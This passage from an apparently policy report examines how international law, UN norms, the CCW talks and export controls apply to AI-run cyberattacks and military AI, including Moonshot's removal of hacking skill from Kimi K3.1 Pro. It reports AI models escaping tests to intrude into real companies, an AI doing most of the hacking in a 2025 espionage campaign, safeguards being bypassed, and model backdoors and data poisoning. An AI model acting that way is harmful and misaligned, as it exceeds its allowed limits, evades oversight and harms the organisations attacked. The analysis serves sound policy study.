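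Timing may matter as much as the wording. According to AMC Insights (2026), an Uppsala University publication, durable verification systems arose when rivals had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. If so, a refusal today is weak evidence of what the same governments would accept after a serious scare.

### A ban on AI-run attacks on power grids

Suppose diplomats propose that no state may use an AI agent to attack another state's power grid. Enforcing this by banning possession of agents with the necessary skills would be difficult, because electricity companies need the same agents to find flaws in their own control systems, and a state could keep a forbidden copy on a disk. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. This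 objection seems right about limits on possession, but it has less force against a rule about what states do with their agents.

Limiting how software is used avoids the need to search for hidden copies. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* recommends regulating behaviour and outcomes instead of technologies, and Vaynman and Volpe reach a similar conclusion about technologies in the dead zone. A blackout, for example, is easy to observe without inspectors, as when hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015.

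The term "AI-run" would be hard to apply, though, because investigators might not be able to tell whether an agent or a person opened the circuit breakers. A state could let an agent do most of the work, as in the 2025 espionage campaign, have an officer click "approve" every few hours, and argue that a human had run the operation. This would exploit the wording of the rule, much as releasing gas from canisters got around a ban on gas projectiles.

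The diplomats would do better to drop the reference to AI and ban every cyberattack that cuts off civilian power. Such a rule would be simpler and would still apply when the technology changed, but the states signing it would have to give up more. No major power is willing to renounce offensive cyber operations, according to RUSI's *UN Norms*, and a power grid is an attractive target for an army trying to slow its enemy's factories and railways. More governments might accept a narrower ban, such as one that applied only in peacetime, but bans with that kind of exception have often failed in war.

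AI also makes accidental violations more likely. An agent told to disable a military radar might attack the civilian grid that powers it, or mistake a real electricity company for part of an exercise, as models did with other companies in the tests that went wrong in 2026. The bombing of London in 1940 suggests that a victim may retaliate if it thinks a mistake was deliberate. And because the ban covers only use, other states can respond only after an attack has happened. Vaynman and Volpe accept this limitation in exchange for an agreement that states can verify. That seems reasonable for a short blackout, but less so for an attack that destroys transformers, which can take more than a year to replace.

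Governments can sometimes control software indirectly by limiting the machine that carries it. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that governments that fear swarms of small armed drones with AI could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles, because inspectors could recognise a missile more easily than they could tell whether its warhead was nuclear. This approach does not work for an attack on a power grid over the internet, because no drone or missile carries the software.

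Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, so limits on hardware could reduce the number of states able to build a model capable of cyberattacks from scratch. These limits do much less to stop attacks by a model that already exists. A break-in like GPT-6.2 Astra's uses so little computing power that no treaty could prevent it without also restricting ordinary office computers. Open-weight models are also only months behind the leading ones.

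A fixed limit on training would also weaken over time. According to figures cited by Lamberth and Scharre, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance on an image test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a model that needed 16,000 chips this year would need 1,000 in three years. Hardware limits would therefore have to tighten steadily. At best, they could delay the spread of models that can attack grids while other measures protected the grids.

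Daley proposes accepting checks that miss some violations, as long as they catch the serious ones early enough for a response. Suppose investigators can prove who was responsible in only 30 percent of attacks on power grids. A state that attacks five times then has an 83 percent chance of getting caught at least once (1 − 0.7^5), if the cases are independent. This might well discourage a campaign of harassment in peacetime, but it would do little to prevent a single attack on the first night of a war, when the attacker may not care about being identified.

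How much uncertainty to accept in verifying a treaty is a political decision. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither figure came from the science of detecting explosions. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed that summer left out underground tests, which would have required on-site inspections.

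An agreement on power grids could follow the same pattern. It would ban causing blackouts, which everybody can see, but not breaking into a control system and waiting. The access Volt Typhoon gained to American networks would not violate it. Many governments would find that unsatisfactory, but a ban on intrusion would require each side to open its most sensitive networks to the other's investigators or to trust accusations it could not check.

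## Which laws, norms and UN forums apply already?

A ban on cyberattacks that cut off civilian power would add to a substantial body of existing law. UN expert groups have agreed since 2013 that international law applies to states' use of information and communications technology. According to *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain* (2025), a policy note from the Dutch think tank HCSS, there has been no significant opposition to applying the same principle to military AI. HCSS considers it harder to regulate how states develop and use AI, and to decide who is legally responsible when something goes wrong.

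### The UN Charter

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other, and Article 51 lets a state defend itself against an "armed attack". Most governments that have published a view apply these rules to cyber operations by comparing an operation's scale and effects with those of an attack with conventional weapons. Under this test, malware that killed villagers by opening a dam would be an armed attack, but stealing tax records would not.

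Nearly all known operations fall well below that line, where the law is less settled. A state may not coerce another in matters the other is free to decide, such as its elections. France holds that breaking into a state's computer systems can also violate its sovereignty, while Britain has said since 2018 that there is no separate sovereignty rule for cyber operations. International law has no general ban on spying. On the British view, the 2025 espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the hacking probably broke the criminal law of several countries but no rule of international law.

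Cheap AI agents make it harder to judge each operation separately. A state could carry out 400 small intrusions in a month that together do as much damage as a bombing raid, even though none comes close to an armed attack. France would let the victim count connected attacks together when deciding whether it has suffered an armed attack. But a government looking for a reason to go to war could usually find enough small incidents to add up.

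Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. If a program disables a foreign server within a second of an alarm, nobody judges at the time whether the response meets those conditions. The program's owners have to decide in advance which situations justify a response, and they will not foresee every situation.

### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies once fighting has begun, whoever started it. Armed forces may attack only military objectives. They must not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions, such as checking that the target is military.

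Most of these rules restrict "attacks", which a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, defines as acts of violence. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts an operation meant to disable a computer as an attack, even if it causes no physical damage. Israel said in 2020 that an operation is an attack only if it is expected to cause physical damage, injury or death, and that data is not an "object" that the law protects. Under Israel's reading, most of the rules on attacks would not apply if an AI agent erased a city's property records in wartime.

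Suppose a commander tells an AI agent to disable an enemy radar. The agent finds that the radar's maintenance company also services a hospital, breaks in through the company and shuts down both the radar and the hospital. The commander had a duty to consider the risk to civilians, but the agent chose its route after the order. Conventional malware can also spread further than its makers planned. In June 2017 NotPetya, hidden in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, spread to companies in dozens of countries and crippled the Danish shipping firm Maersk. A commander could give the agent a list of permitted addresses and a time limit, which would protect the hospital but might also keep the agent from reaching the radar.

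The same rules protect civilian AI systems and the buildings that house them. A data centre that handles a bank's payments is civilian. If it also runs an army's image model, it can become a military objective, provided it contributes effectively to military action and disabling it offers a definite advantage. The attacker must still weigh the damage to the bank and its customers. Whether Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 met these conditions depends on what military work the sites did and what Iran knew about it, and neither is public.

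Iran made a similar complaint in July 2026, when its delegate accused the United States and Israel of combining physical strikes and cyberattacks on Iranian telecommunications, data centres and AI infrastructure, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). The delegate said there had been more than 100 cyberattacks a day in the war that began that February. This figure is one party's claim, and it does not establish whether the attacks were lawful, because a website outage and a wrecked hospital network would each count as one attack.

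### Weapons reviews for systems that keep changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review and need not publish the result, and few governments have publicly described their procedures. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

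The image model at the invented brigade headquarters is probably not a weapon, but it might be a "means or method of warfare", which is a broader term. Reviewing it would be sensible, though the treaty does not clearly require a review.

It is also unclear when a model that keeps changing becomes a new weapon. Suppose the contractor retrains the image model every two weeks because the enemy keeps repainting its trucks. The reviewers want to know how often the model mistakes an ambulance for an army truck. If its error rate were 1 percent, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of classifying 300 pictures of ambulances without an error (0.99^300), so a clean run on 300 pictures is fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1 percent. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 pictures. With 26 updates a year, the reviewers would need 78,000 new pictures of ambulances annually.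 If they reused the same 3,000, the contractor would gradually adjust the model to do well on those.

A practical compromise would be to review the update procedure along with the first version. The reviewers could limit what an update may change, and require a full review if the model must recognise a new kind of target, is used on different terrain or fails a standard test. An update that adds striped trucks would then go through in a day, while one that adds people would need another full legal review. This does not work for a model that continues to learn in the field, because it may change without anyone examining the result. The reviewers could require the army to switch off learning before deployment, but the model would then adapt more slowly to the enemy's tricks.

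AI agents for hacking are even harder to review. A US Air Force instruction of 2011 required legal reviews of cyber capabilities as well as weapons, but people built such tools in advance then. If an agent writes a new exploit during an operation, lawyers can't review it before it is used unless the operation pauses. They could instead review the agent's restrictions and its behaviour in tests. But Claude's intrusions into real companies in 2026 suggest that good behaviour on a test network is limited evidence of what an agent will do elsewhere.

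### Who answers for an unforeseen effect?

A state is legally responsible for an act if the act counts as its own and breaks one of its obligations. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do in their official role, even when soldiers exceed their orders. An AI agent has no separate legal existence, so a state cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software its soldiers used. Boutin notes in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that scholars have studied this question relatively little and have concentrated on autonomous weapons.

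It can be harder to show that the state broke a rule. The ban on excessive civilian harm depends on the harm that a commander expected or should have expected. If an army tested its agent 1,000 times and the agent then shut down a hospital in a way no test had shown, patients could die without anyone violating the law of armed conflict. The same mistake a month later could break the law, because the army would by then know of the risk. An army that skipped the tests would have a much weaker defence, but outsiders would seldom see the test records. Convicting an individual officer of a war crime would be harder still, since this usually requires proof of intent or knowledge.

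A state is responsible for what private hackers do if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States was not responsible for everything the Nicaraguan Contra rebels did, although it had financed and trained them. According to *EU Statement* (2026), published in July by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), Russian security services hire companies and individuals for malicious cyber work, and states use such proxies to deny involvement. AI probably makes the problem worse, because a small contractor with a capable model can now do work that used to need a government agency.

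Companies can also cause an incident that no government wanted. The US government did not order the intrusions that AI models carried out when they broke out of their tests in 2026, so under these rules the intrusions were not acts of the United States. A government may still be at fault if it knows that someone is using its territory to harm another state and fails to act. The US government could hardly have known about intrusions that Anthropic found only when it searched its own records.

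A state that suffers a wrongful act can demand compensation and take countermeasures. These are steps short of force that would otherwise be unlawful, such as breaking into the attacker's servers to stop the attack. The victim may take them only against the state responsible. If it blames the wrong state because an AI agent left few clues, its countermeasures are unlawful.

### The 11 norms of 2015

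In 2015 experts from 20 states, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on 11 norms for responsible state behaviour in the use of information and communications technology (ICT). That December the UN General Assembly called on all member states to be guided by them. The norms are voluntary, so breaching one has no legal consequences unless the act also breaks a binding rule. None mentions AI, but each could apply to a case that involves it.

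| What states should do (abridged) | A case that involves AI |
|---|---|
| Cooperate to make ICT more secure | Sharing test results on models that can hack |
| Consider all the evidence before blaming a state | An agent's methods do not identify its operator |
| Not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts | A group rents local AI chips to attack a neighbour |
| Help each other against criminal and terrorist use | Tracing a gang that runs an open-weight model |
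| Respect human rights, including privacy | Software that reads intercepted messages in bulk |
| Not damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law | An agent shuts down a power grid |
| Protect their own critical infrastructure | Searching the grid's software for flaws with AI |
| Answer requests for help from states under attack | Lending experts and models to find an intruder |
| Protect supply chains and curb malicious tools and hidden functions | A backdoor in a widely used base model |
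| Encourage the reporting of vulnerabilities and share remedies | A model finds 500 flaws in a week |
| Not harm other states' emergency response teams or misuse their own | An agent treats such a team's computers as one more target |

The norm on critical infrastructure comes closest to the power grid ban discussed earlier, but it is much weaker. It covers only activity that is "contrary to [a state's] obligations under international law", so it adds little where governments disagree about those obligations. Like the proposed ban, it arguably does not cover a group that breaks in and waits.

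In December 2015, five months after the experts had finished, hackers caused the blackout in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack, although a Russian expert had helped to write the norms. Still, the norms give governments an agreed standard for complaints. The EU, for example, cited two of them in its statement on Russian proxies.

The experts failed to agree on a further report in 2017. Cuba and some other members would not accept explicit references to self-defence and the law of armed conflict. Cuba thought such references would turn cyberspace into a theatre of war. By 2021 a new group had found wording that acknowledged both the law of armed conflict and the fear that referring to it would encourage conflict.

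### From temporary groups to the Global Mechanism

A working group open to all UN members took over the subject and held its last session from 7 to 11 July 2025, chaired by Singapore's ambassador Burhan Gafoor. Its final report noted a need to secure AI systems and their training data, according to IISD, a Canadian institute that reports on UN meetings. The reference is only a modest sentence in a long report, but it gives states a reason to discuss data poisoning in a forum about networks. Governments had disagreed about how far the group's mandate should extend, especially on cybercrime, disinformation and data governance, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*.

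The group's successor, the Global Mechanism, is permanent. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* describes five-year cycles in which states will hold annual plenaries and meetings of two thematic groups for four years, and then a review conference. The plenary decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision. The thematic groups are informal and cannot make decisions.

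EU Cyber Direct argues that a permanent forum can take up new technology as it appears, but has no deadline to work towards. The old working groups reached agreements partly because their mandates were about to expire. The Mechanism has inherited the 11 norms, the agreement that international law applies and several confidence-building measures, including a directory of national contact points. It has also inherited the dispute over whether states need a treaty.

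When states met in March 2026 to organise the Mechanism, they could not agree on an agenda or on who should run the thematic groups, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. They adopted the agenda at the first substantive plenary, held in New York from 20 to 24 July. The Chair, El Salvador's ambassador Egriselda López, confirmed Australia and Egypt as leaders of the group on emerging ICT threats and the effects of new technology on critical infrastructure. Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the group on helping states build their skills and institutions. These details come from UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary the institute prepared with AI tools and then checked. Both groups were due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December.

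According to the United Nations transcript, the Dutch delegate warned in July that language models help attackers write phishing messages and find zero-day vulnerabilities, and that AI agents were speeding this up. The delegate added that defenders should use the same tools. The EEAS statement for the EU described AI models that exploit zero-day vulnerabilities almost as soon as they are discovered. In the same transcript, Egypt asked for discussions of real cases with an agreed pool of experts and called talks without them a waste of time. Iran wanted the Mechanism to deal with threats that states had already named, such as false-flag operations, before it added new ones.

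Egypt may have trouble getting its experts admitted. States blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part. A single objection was enough, and the objecting state didn't have to give a reason. Some of these organisations run or defend the networks under discussion. Western governments complained about the exclusions but also raised objections themselves. Estonia, with EU support, objected to the Russian security company Positive Technologies because the company was allegedly helping Russian cyber operations.

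### Military AI at the General Assembly and the REAIM summits

Talks on military AI beyond autonomous weapons began outside the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. In 2023, the United States separately drew up a political declaration on military AI and autonomy, which more than 50 states have joined. Persi Paoli and colleagues credit both with preparing the ground for the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, 79/239.

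The Hague summit of February 2023 ended with a call to action that both China and the United States supported. The Seoul summit of September 2024 produced a more detailed document, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, which affirms that states must develop and use military AI in accordance with international law, and stresses the importance of national strategies, standards and laws. About 60 states endorsed it, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries endorsed the final declaration. This time neither China nor the United States endorsed it.

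American votes at the UN changed in the same way. In 2024 only Russia and North Korea had voted against resolution 79/239. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, list who opposed or abstained on the two resolutions that the Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025:

| Resolution | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/57, autonomous weapons | 164 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |
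| 80/58, military AI | 167 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia |

The United States had voted for the previous year's resolution on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues think its new government, growing tension between states and objections to the text likely explain why its position changed.

Some states opposed Resolution 80/58, although it required very little of them. It scheduled three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, open to all states as well as companies, researchers and civil society, where governments could share their views on an earlier report by the UN Secretary-General. That report had recommended a dedicated UN process on military AI. The exchanges were a step towards such a process, but they were not a negotiation.

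Many governments have yet to form a position on the subject. Only 31 states sent the Secretary-General their views on military AI, compared with 73 for a similar report on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Many of these 31 states wanted rules about how armed forces use AI, not about the technology itself. Several arms control researchers recommend the same approach for software.

The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and prepares these resolutions, took up autonomous weapons again in autumn 2026. Support stayed about the same, with 163 states in favour according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

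A vote on civilian AI in the Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, was much closer. In late November, the committee approved a resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over American and EU objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that Russia drafted the text, that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and that it does not cover military uses. The UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance also exclude military uses.

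### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has led the discussions since 2017. The experts agree that the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Many governments support banning autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and restricting the rest, but they disagree on which weapons belong in which group.

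Two of the experts' disagreements about definitions matter for cyber operations. The first was over the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep it. Most other states wanted to drop it, partly because the word might exempt weapons that only injure people or damage property. An AI agent that wrecked a power station's turbines would be one such weapon, although the CCW talks have concentrated on physical weapons. The second was over whether a weapon must identify, select and engage its target to count as autonomous, or only select and engage it. Under either definition, the brigade's image model falls outside the talks, because officers choose the targets and give the order to fire.

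The experts made more progress on the human role. Most states came to support the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC believe the law already implicitly requires such control. The United States sees it as useful guidance for obeying the law. If the American view is right, an army could legally use a weapon without human control as long as the weapon distinguished soldiers from civilians well enough.

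In September 2025, 42 states, including 15 of the EU's 27 members, signed a statement that they were ready to negotiate an instrument, without specifying whether it should be binding. The experts' mandate ended in 2026, which left the decision to the CCW's review conference in Geneva that November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them.

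The CCW also works by consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written from a pro-treaty standpoint, follows the text through the last night of negotiations. A clear majority had at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Supporters of a treaty then weakened it step by step to keep Russia and the United States on board. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

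The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to write an instrument, and only then will states decide whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Either Russia or the United States can still stop the instrument from becoming law.

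### Cases that fall between the forums

Smaller countries have practical reasons not to want the link between AI and ICT security discussed in every forum, because a delegation of two people cannot follow four processes. In July, New Zealand told the Mechanism that it should not duplicate other UN work on AI, but should concentrate on "building shared understanding of the implications of AI for cybersecurity" and leave wider questions of AI governance to other forums.

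This division of labour is reasonable for AI as a hacking tool, but it works less well for attacks on military AI, which involve both subjects. The table gives a rough reading of the mandates for a few cases.

| Case | ICT forum | Military AI exchanges | Autonomous weapons talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state's AI agent cuts off a foreign power grid | Yes | Perhaps | Probably not |
| A rival poisons the brigade's training data | Probably | Yes | Only if the model controls a weapon |
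| The image model misleads officers, who shell a school | No | Yes | Probably not |
| A drone chooses and strikes its own target | No | Mostly left to the CCW | Yes |
| A company's AI test breaks into a foreign defence ministry | Probably | Probably not | No |

Every case could be discussed in at least one forum. But diplomats in the ICT forum know about intrusions and attribution, while those who discuss military AI know about targeting and human control. If a rival poisoned the image model and the brigade then shelled a school, the first group would discuss the break-in at the contractor and the second would discuss the officers' duty to check the target, so neither would consider the whole incident.

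López chairs the Global Mechanism and co-chairs the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EU Cyber Direct sees this as a chance to connect the two, but warns that they could easily remain separate despite her role in both. Even if she connects them, the Global Dialogue is restricted to civilian AI, so it would not cover the brigade's model.

In September 2026, UNIDIR published *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), which covers what discussions of military AI can learn from ICT security, including lessons on cooperation, accountability and confidence-building. Some of the 11 ICT norms would need little change to apply to military AI. For example, states that promise to keep hidden functions out of software could also promise to keep backdoors out of AI models, although these backdoors are harder to find.

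The norm on reporting vulnerabilities is harder to apply to military AI. It is meant for flaws that a supplier can repair once told about them, but the weaknesses of an image model may have no complete repair, and any enemy could learn from a public report how to hide a truck from the model. Norms about critical infrastructure do not help much either if the target is an army's own system, which an enemy may lawfully attack in war.

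### Who wants a treaty, and why?

Russia wants a treaty on ICT security but opposes one on autonomous weapons. Its delegation pressed for binding agreements on information security at the July plenary, according to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a report from a Russian information-security association. Russia argues that voluntary promises bind nobody, and it submitted an outline for a convention with a few partners in 2023. But in the CCW talks, it says existing law already covers autonomous weapons.

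National interests help explain the two positions. Russia's idea of information security includes protection from foreign content as well as from malware, so an ICT treaty on its terms could support state control of the internet. A treaty on autonomous weapons could restrict drones that its army is developing during a war. Western governments have opposed the ICT treaty partly because it could support such control. They also think that negotiations would take many years, that nobody could verify compliance and that states should first keep their existing commitments. The Netherlands made this last argument in July, when it called for adequate implementation of the existing framework.

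The United States prefers voluntary norms in both cases. At the CCW conference it favoured non-binding measures over new prohibitions. A country with a technological lead has a reason to avoid limits that its rivals might secretly ignore. It is harder to explain this way why the United States opposed three days of informal talks on military AI, which could not have imposed any limits.

Most supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that existing law was not written for machines that choose targets. They also fear that countries will interpret "human control" in whatever way suits their weapons. Binding law also appeals to smaller countries because they cannot deter a cyberattack by threatening to launch one themselves. The Bahamas told the Mechanism that voluntary norms should serve binding obligations and not replace them, although it was referring to existing law and did not call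 for a new treaty.

The historical evidence doesn't clearly favor either side. If fear of retaliation matters more than legal status, as Lamberth and Scharre found, a precise political promise could do as much as a vague treaty. But retaliation requires the victim to know who broke the rule, which is often possible after a gas attack and much less certain after a break-in by an AI agent. A treaty can also lead to rules that bind the companies that build AI models, because governments usually have to pass national laws to carry it out.

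Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could now leave the CCW. Governments negotiated bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 outside the UN, where no single state could veto them. Løvold argues that they will have to do so again. China, Russia and the United States never joined either ban, but over 100 other countries did, and most of them stopped using the weapons. States could negotiate a treaty on AI and cyber operations the same way, but those accused of the largest operations would probably not join.

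## Can the spread of offensive AI capabilities be limited?

Governments can restrict exports without a treaty, and companies can decide who gets their products. These measures are a form of non-proliferation, which aims to keep a weapon from spreading to new owners but leaves existing owners armed. Nuclear non-proliferation has kept the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, partly because bomb material is scarce and hard to make. Anyone can copy a hacking tool or an AI model, so suppliers can usually only hope to delay its spread. The delay helps if defenders use it to repair their systems.

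### The Wassenaar rules on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 states that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods for which exporters need a government licence. Each member applies the lists through its own laws. The United States and Russia belong to it, but China does not.

In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement to add "intrusion software" to its control lists, after the Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with Western products. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, explains that the term covers software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that either extracts data or makes a program run commands from outside. The rules required licences for the products that operate or deliver this software, such as the toolkits companies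 sell to police forces, and for the technology used to develop it. They did not control the software itself, because researchers need to exchange samples of malware.

Security researchers objected that their own work fitted the description. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, use much the same tools as criminals. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rules in 2015, it indicated that researchers might need a licence to send an exploit abroad or even share one with a foreign colleague. An American who found a flaw in a German company's software might have had to wait for a licence before showing the company how an attacker could use it. According to an opinion article in The Hill, the rules would have required licences for nearly anyone whose defensive work involved such exports.

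The department withdrew its proposal. In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technology that people share to report vulnerabilities or respond to incidents, and limited the software rule to programs specially designed for the command and control of intrusion software. The United States adopted its own version in 2021, with a broad exception for ordinary security work.

The Wassenaar rules can delay a spyware company's sales from a member state, since officials can ask who the customer is. But they can also approve a sale to a friendly government, and a rejected customer can look for a seller in a non-member country. The rules probably do not cover AI models, because a general-purpose model that writes exploits on request was not "specially designed" to do so. Wassenaar's software controls also exempt programs that anyone can freely obtain, which would include open-weight models.

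### Export controls on chips and models

Chips are easier to control because a few companies make the best ones and customs officers can find them in shipments. The US rule on selling advanced chips to China took effect on 7 October 2022 (Token Runner, *Beijing's Turn*, 2026). The US government has since changed its chip policy several times. In May 2025 it rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip exports country by country. That December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip well above the previous limit, to approved Chinese customers.

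Chip controls make it slower and more expensive to train a model and to run many copies of it. Chinese developers can get around the controls by renting chips in other countries, buying Chinese chips, distilling American models or smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the leading American models despite the controls, though without the controls they might have caught up entirely. Chip controls are probably the supply-side measure that hurts defenders outside China least, because they take away none of those defenders' tools.

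In June 2026 the US government extended export controls to AI models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes an order of 12 June that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use their full hacking ability. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

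Two weeks later the department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, including American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls completely on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Meanwhile, a hospital abroad that used Fable to check its software lost access to the model, as did an attacker, and the attacker could switch to an open-weight model.

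The order's legal basis was also doubtful. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had not treated the remote use of cloud software as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a customer who asks the model a question never sees its parameters. The export rules also let companies share the compiled form of a program with foreigners in the United States, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. That would weaken a government argument that access is an export because a customer who asks enough questions can distill the model.

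China proposed its own export controls on 16 October. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) lists 40 technologies that the government plans to restrict, including 23 AI technologies, and requires exporters to register them in the meantime. The draft would ban the export of technology for generating malware with AI and require licences to export technology for finding vulnerabilities with AI. However, the ministry's spokesperson said that companies releasing AI technology as open source would qualify for nearly automatic approval, and that technology already in the public domain would be exempt.

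The American order also covered remote access, while the Chinese draft excludes it, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. On this point the Chinese approach makes more sense for non-proliferation, because a company that serves a model remotely can watch for misuse and close accounts, as Anthropic did during the 2025 espionage campaign. But easy approval for open-source releases favours the one form of export that cannot be reversed. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them.

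In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's parameters, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are one candidate, although limiting them also slows down harmless users.

### Models for vetted users only

AI companies have also voluntarily restricted access to their models. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity on the company's own risk scale. OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

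Restricted release gives defenders a head start, because vetted users can search their software for flaws with the new model and install patches before attackers have anything as good. It probably delays unskilled criminals the most, since a major intelligence service can steal a vetted user's password or the model itself, and a state with its own AI industry can build an equivalent. If a company instead releases a model widely and blocks only its hacking abilities, attackers can look for ways around the block, as the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign did.

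Limiting access to a vetted group hurts the defenders outside it. A company choosing trusted testers will naturally think of banks, power companies and large software makers. It may leave out a volunteer who maintains a small program they all use, or a hospital in a country that the company's government distrusts. Companies could admit more of these defenders, but each additional account has a password that attackers could steal.

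### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot vet the people who use it. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking before releasing it in October 2026 and publishing its parameters in early November. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed the model's hacking ability kept rising as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The company traced the increase to security material in the later training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

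Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the vulnerable program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to write an exploit that let it run any command. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released one on 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

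Training had added 57.5 points since K3, and filtering removed 9.5 of them, about a sixth. This doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, which matters somewhat to an attacker who needs one particular exploit but much less to one who can pick another target. Much of the skill needed to write an exploit is ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the product.

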